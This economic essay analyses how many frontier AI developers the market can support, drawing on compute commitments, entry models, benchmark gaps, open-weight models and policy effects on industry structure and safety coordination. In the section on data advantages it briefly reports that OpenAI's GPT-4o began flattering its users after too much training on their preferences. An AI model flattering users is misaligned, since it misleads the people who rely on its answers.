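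Computing also becomes a fixed cost when a developer signs long contracts for it. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at $441 billion, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. These figures equal 13 to 25 years of revenue at the first-half rate of sales. But Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that its compute bill would be around $600 billion and in July that it would be $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

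### Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can supply more cheaply than two could. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) that AI is probably one. Training costs a lot but each query costs little, so the average cost per query falls as queries increase. The company with the most users also collects the most data, which it uses to improve its product and attract still more users.

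OpenAI's 2025 accounts fit the part of this argument about costs. Two companies that each spent $19 billion on research and $9 billion on serving users would spend $56 billion in total. One company with a $19 billion research budget and both sets of users would spend $37 billion, a third less.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that a fixed cost matters only relative to the size of the market. They write that GPT-4 cost roughly $100 million to train and GPT-5 perhaps $1 billion, while serving ChatGPT's users cost about $5 billion and OpenAI expected revenue above $13 billion. By those numbers, the fixed cost is small relative to the market. But they count the training run and leave out most of the research. They attribute developers' losses to heavy spending on research and growth, which is fair, but a developer that stopped spending on research would soon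 fall behind the frontier. For a company that wants to stay there, $19 billion is the more relevant figure.

Another of their points is more convincing. A factory that could make all the world's ping-pong balls would be a natural monopoly only until it reached capacity. After that, a second firm might build the next factory just as cheaply. A trained model never wears out or runs out of capacity, but the data centres that run it do. The larger the share of costs that goes on running the model for users, the smaller the saving from having one company do everything.

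Even if it would cost least to have one company build frontier AI, having several may be worth the extra expense. Goldstein and Salib note that OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (word fragments) for its best public model in January 2025 and $1.25 for a better one that August. A monopolist would have had less reason to cut its price.

Korinek and Vipra worry about "tipping", in which one firm's early lead grows until it has the market almost to itself. Online platforms went through years of losses and rapid entry before a shake-out left one or two winners. Like those platforms, AI has large fixed costs and customers who are somewhat reluctant to switch. But it mostly lacks direct network effects, since a chatbot doesn't improve for one person just because a friend uses it too. The early record doesn't suggest tipping either. When Korinek and Vipra circulated a first draft in September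 2023, GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4.

### How many developers the market can pay for

The cost argument is about how many companies could build frontier AI most cheaply. The actual number may differ, because companies enter as long as they expect to cover their fixed costs.

Suppose customers spend a total of S on frontier models, whatever the price, and N equal companies each decide how much to supply. This is a reasonable first description of AI, because developers commit to data centres years ahead and then sell the capacity they have. A company that supplies more pushes down the price of everything it already sells. The larger its share, the more this hurts, so companies with large shares hold back. With N companies, the gap between price and marginal cost comes out at 1/N of the price. Each company has revenue of S/N,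 so each earns S/N² before its fixed cost F. Entry stops when S/N² has fallen to F, which gives

N = √(S/F)

With S = 100 and F = 4, N is 5. Each of the five companies earns 4, exactly its fixed cost. If a sixth entered, each would earn 2.8.

| Change | S | F | N | Companies that can cover their costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Spending quadruples, fixed cost unchanged | 400 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
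| Both quadruple | 400 | 16 | 5 | 5 |
| Spending quadruples, fixed cost rises 16-fold | 400 | 64 | 2.5 | 2 |

Quadrupling the market only doubles the number of companies, because each entrant also lowers the price.

If F is OpenAI's research budget of $19 billion, a market with three developers needs sales of 9 × 19, or $171 billion a year, and one with five needs $475 billion. Anthropic's sales ran at about $33 billion a year in the first half of 2026, and Goldstein and Salib cite a March report that OpenAI's sales had passed $25 billion a year. Together that is $58 billion, enough for 1.7 developers. Including Google's sales would raise that number somewhat, but investors in these companies plainly expect the market to grow.

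The formula also assumes that every developer must cover its costs with revenue from its models. Google, Meta and Amazon can pay for research with revenue from advertising, shopping or cloud computing, and may accept losses on models to protect those businesses. Meta gave away its Llama models partly because it earned its money from advertising. Companies like these can keep the number of developers above N for a long time, though probably not forever.

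### Why a bigger market may not mean more developers

The fixed cost F depends on firms' own choices. The economist John Sutton argued in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that where buyers respond to quality, firms choose how much to spend on it, and a bigger market makes it worth spending more. Fixed costs then rise with the market, and the number of firms stays small however large the market gets (the third row of the table). Frontier AI fits Sutton's description closely, since developers can improve their models unusually reliably by spending more.

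Whether N rises or falls depends on whether the market or fixed costs grow faster. OpenAI's monthly revenue doubled during 2025, from $1 billion to $2 billion, according to Cailian Press. If the whole market doubled every year while fixed costs grew 3.09-fold, N would fall by about a fifth annually, from 5 to 2.6 after three years. If sales also tripled each year, N would stay roughly steady. Total research budgets may be growing more slowly than the cost of the largest training runs, so this calculation is more useful as a warning that N could fall than as a forecast.

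Sutton's other point is that stronger price competition leaves room for fewer firms. If each company keeps a margin m on its sales, it earns mS/N before fixed costs, and companies enter until N = mS/F. With S = 100 and F = 4, a margin of 20% supports five companies and a margin of 10% only two. If the products were identical and customers always bought the cheapest, two sellers would push the price down to marginal cost. Neither could recover its research spending, so only one would survive.

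In 2024, Korinek and Vipra thought competition among developers was close to this extreme, with prices barely covering the cost of serving the models. That no longer describes Anthropic, which in early 2026 had at least 45 cents of each dollar of revenue left after paying for computing and infrastructure. Prices are still falling, though. OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below its predecessor (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026), and Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon at half price (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

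Large price differences also persist between models with similar scores. In Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Google's Neon scores 59 on coding work and costs $6.86 a task, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 58 and costs $15.47. Anthropic could hardly charge more than twice as much if customers saw the two as interchangeable.

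### The cost of staying a little behind

The strongest reason to expect more developers is that the computing needed to match an earlier frontier model falls quickly. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold each year. Korinek and Vipra report that the computing used in leading training runs grew 4.1-fold each year. A follower therefore needs 1/(4.1 × 2.8), or about 9%, of the computing in the leader's current run to match the leader of a year ago.

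| Distance behind the leader | Computing for the final run, as a share of the leader's |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 54% |
| 6 months | 29% |
| 12 months | 9% |
| 24 months | 0.7% |

Goldstein and Salib call a model that matches the leader six months later "cheap". By this arithmetic it needs nearly a third of the leader's computing, which on the earlier extrapolation would cost over $1 billion. A year or two behind really is cheap. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model for just over $5 million in late 2024, and it far outperformed GPT-4, which had cost over $100 million. (The $5 million leaves out the research that made the cheap run possible.)

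The table assumes that followers learn the leaders' methods immediately. Developers have become much more secretive since 2022, which raises followers' costs. But a follower can train its model on answers from a leading model, which is easier than discovering how to produce them. Leaders can forbid this in their terms of use, but they can't easily hide answers from rivals while selling them to the public.

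Open-weight models make these savings available to everyone. Any company with enough chips can run one, so its price tends towards the cost of running it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September the best open model scored three points below the best closed model, at 60% of the price. A closed developer can therefore charge a high price only for work that open models can't yet do. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, describes open models as permanently catching up, because closed models keep becoming capable of more valuable tasks.

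This limits the leaders' pricing power but doesn't necessarily increase their number. If customers move their easier work to open models, S shrinks for frontier developers while F stays the same, so fewer of them can cover their costs. Cheap followers could therefore make AI more competitive overall while leaving fewer companies at the frontier.

Differences between the leading models have the opposite effect, because they weaken price competition. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. In Artificial Analysis' October tests, five companies each had a model that led at least one of nine evaluations.

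Customers can also use several suppliers at once. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and Peng, 2025) found that models gained and lost market share quickly and that no model led in every use. Switching is harder for a company that has built its procedures around one supplier's tools, and a flat monthly subscription discourages people from paying for two. Using several suppliers is probably the norm among programmers and large buyers, and much less common among everyone else.

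### Advantages that may grow with the lead

The oldest argument that a lead in AI can reinforce itself is that leading companies collect more user data. Goldstein and Salib argue that reinforcement learning in virtual environments has made user data almost irrelevant, and that training too much on users' preferences can make a model worse, as when OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users. That was a good description of 2025, but Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes reinforcement learning directly from user feedback as a possible way for closed developers to pull ahead of open ones. A company whose agent works for millions of customers gets evidence about which of the agent's attempts succeeded, while a company that only publishes weights does not. Goldstein and Salib also allow that data from use could matter in trades such as electrical work, where a model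 would have to learn on the job.

Chips are scarce, and one estimate in early 2024 put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors at 98%. Google designs its own chips, and Amazon and Microsoft have been developing theirs. This weakens Nvidia's hold on the market but mainly helps companies that were already large. *Old Moats for New Models* (Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Krieger and Abhishek Nagaraj, 2024) argues that even if knowledge of how to build a model spreads, newcomers still need specialised infrastructure, and whoever controls it can keep them in a subordinate role.

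Cloud companies also own stakes in developers. Microsoft had put close to $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024, and Alphabet and Amazon have invested in Anthropic while building their own models. If an investor can influence a developer's access to computing, the number of separate companies overstates how many compete independently.

Raising money is a barrier for most would-be entrants, but evidently not for all. Anthropic, founded in 2021, has raised $141 billion, according to Mowshowitz. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three on a leading benchmark within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra take as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can enter. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google fell behind in 2026 and then returned to the top three with a model 23 points above its previous large one. So far, a rich company can apparently catch up after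 falling behind.

The most serious threat to this openness is what Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop, in which a developer with better internal models uses them to build the next model faster. Suppose each month of lead makes a developer 10% faster than its rival. A two-month lead then grows by about 0.2 months in the first month and doubles in about seven months. If the rival can also close 15% of the gap each month by copying, the lead shrinks instead. Whether the lead grows depends on which percentage is larger, and nobody has good estimates of either.

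Developers take the loop seriously. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its share-offering documents, Anthropic has made the loop the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without the loop. No developer has a runaway lead in public rankings yet. Between 27 October and 17 November 2026, first place on Artificial Analysis' main index passed from Anthropic to Google and back to Anthropic. But the loop runs on internal models, so a developer could have a lead that doesn't show in public rankings.

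### Three developers, or seven

The number of frontier developers depends on how far behind a company can be and still count. Here a company counts if it trains its own general-purpose models and its best released model is no more than two months behind the best released by anyone. By that definition, there are three frontier developers in early December 2026.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' index, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with 62 points and Google's Gemini 4 Neon with 61. In late October the best score was still 59, so OpenAI and Google are at most about six weeks behind Anthropic.

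*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models are behind closed ones, by finding when a closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

| Allowed gap | Developers that qualify | Number |
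|---|---|---|
| Two months | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 3 |
| Four months | The same, plus Moonshot | 4 |
| Six months | The same, plus Amazon and probably Meta and xAI | 5 to 7 |

Meta and xAI are harder to classify. In late October, neither had a model above 50 points on the main index, while the leader had 58. But on a test of office work, Artificial Analysis scored Meta's Muse Wonder at 1,659 and xAI's Grok 4.7 at 1,638, close to Kimi's 1,678 and ahead of Google's best model at the time.

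Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier vary a lot with the method. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and that gap will keep growing by a day each day until a better open model appears. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a gap of six to seven months for hacking and other cybersecurity skills.

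The best closed model leads the best open-weight model by more on harder tests. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October so that 60% of it relied on private questions or answers, the lead grew from 3 points to 12. Developers can't prepare for private questions, so older tests probably made the followers look closer than they were. Kimi still scored 45% on a private set of hard physics problems, against 72% for the leader, so its results don't come only from practising on public questions.

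### What governments can change

Governments affect both the cost of building a model and the size of the market for it. American export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy. According to Korinek and Vipra, China responded by supporting its own chip industry, including with a $47.5 billion state fund, while the United States approved more than $50 billion for its chip industry and the European Union approved €43 billion.

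Restrictions that split the world market can increase the number of developers. With S = 100 and F = 4, a single world market supports five developers. If it splits into two equal halves, each closed to the other's developers, S is 50 and N is 3.5 in each half. Each half then supports three developers, so the world has six, but each customer can choose from only three. If scarce chips double the fixed cost in one half, that half supports only two developers, and the world total falls back to five.

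Rules about releasing models have less obvious effects. If mandatory testing adds 1 to a fixed cost of 4, N falls from 5 to 4.5, and one developer has to leave the market. If a government had instead made closed developers wait 30 days before each release and exempted foreign open-weight developers, Kimi would have been 34 days behind at its release instead of 64. But if Moonshot depends on studying the leaders' public models, the delay would have slowed it too.

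Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have removed the cheapest alternatives to closed models, raising prices for everyone who uses AI. It would also have increased spending on closed models and possibly the number of companies able to build them.

Governments could also accept a single supplier and regulate its prices, as American states did with electricity. Goldstein and Salib think this would be a disaster for AI, because nobody can predict which line of research will work, so many companies need to try different ones. Their objection is persuasive while models improve this quickly. It would be weaker if progress stalled and frontier models became as standardized as electricity.

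### One developer, a few or many

A single frontier developer is most likely if the research feedback loop improves the leader's models faster than rivals can copy them. A price war between companies with near-identical models could also leave only one, but the models do differ, and rich owners can absorb losses for years. A warning sign would be one company widening its lead for a year or more while its rivals' research spending fell relative to its own.

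For the frontier to support many developers, say ten or more, sales would need to grow much faster than fixed costs. If fixed costs (F) stayed the same, sales would have to quadruple for the number of developers (N) to rise from 5 to 10. Sales could outgrow fixed costs if larger training runs stopped producing better models, since developers would then have little reason to keep raising their spending.

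In the middle case, fixed costs and sales grow at similar rates, and the number of companies stays between about two and five. This seems the most likely outcome for the next few years, because it requires no change and because developers raise their spending as the market grows, as Sutton's theory predicts. Which companies are in the group could still change. Goldstein and Salib sketch a future with four leading companies, each with $10 trillion in revenue and a profit margin of 1%. Four is plausible, but companies that can charge little more than the cost of running their models will struggle to pay for research on today's scale, so either margins have to be higher than 1% or research spending has to fall a long way.

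The number of companies matters for safety because a developer may be unwilling to slow down or take expensive precautions unless its rivals do the same. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic will not pace its frontier development alone and wants any limits to apply across the industry. An agreement among three companies requires trust between three pairs of rivals, while an agreement among seven requires it between 21. Having fewer parties should also make cheating easier to notice. A single developer would have no rivals to race, but it would also have no competitor to expose its mistakes or offer an alternative if it misused its position. Korinek and Vipra warn that its power would reach well beyond the economy.

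An agreement to pause also has to include the companies just behind the leaders. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all stopped improving their public models, Moonshot would catch up in about three months at its recent pace, and Amazon in about six. Moonshot might take longer without new models to learn from. But a pause much longer than three months would probably need a Chinese company's consent, and therefore the cooperation of the US and Chinese governments, which are trying to limit each other's access to chips.
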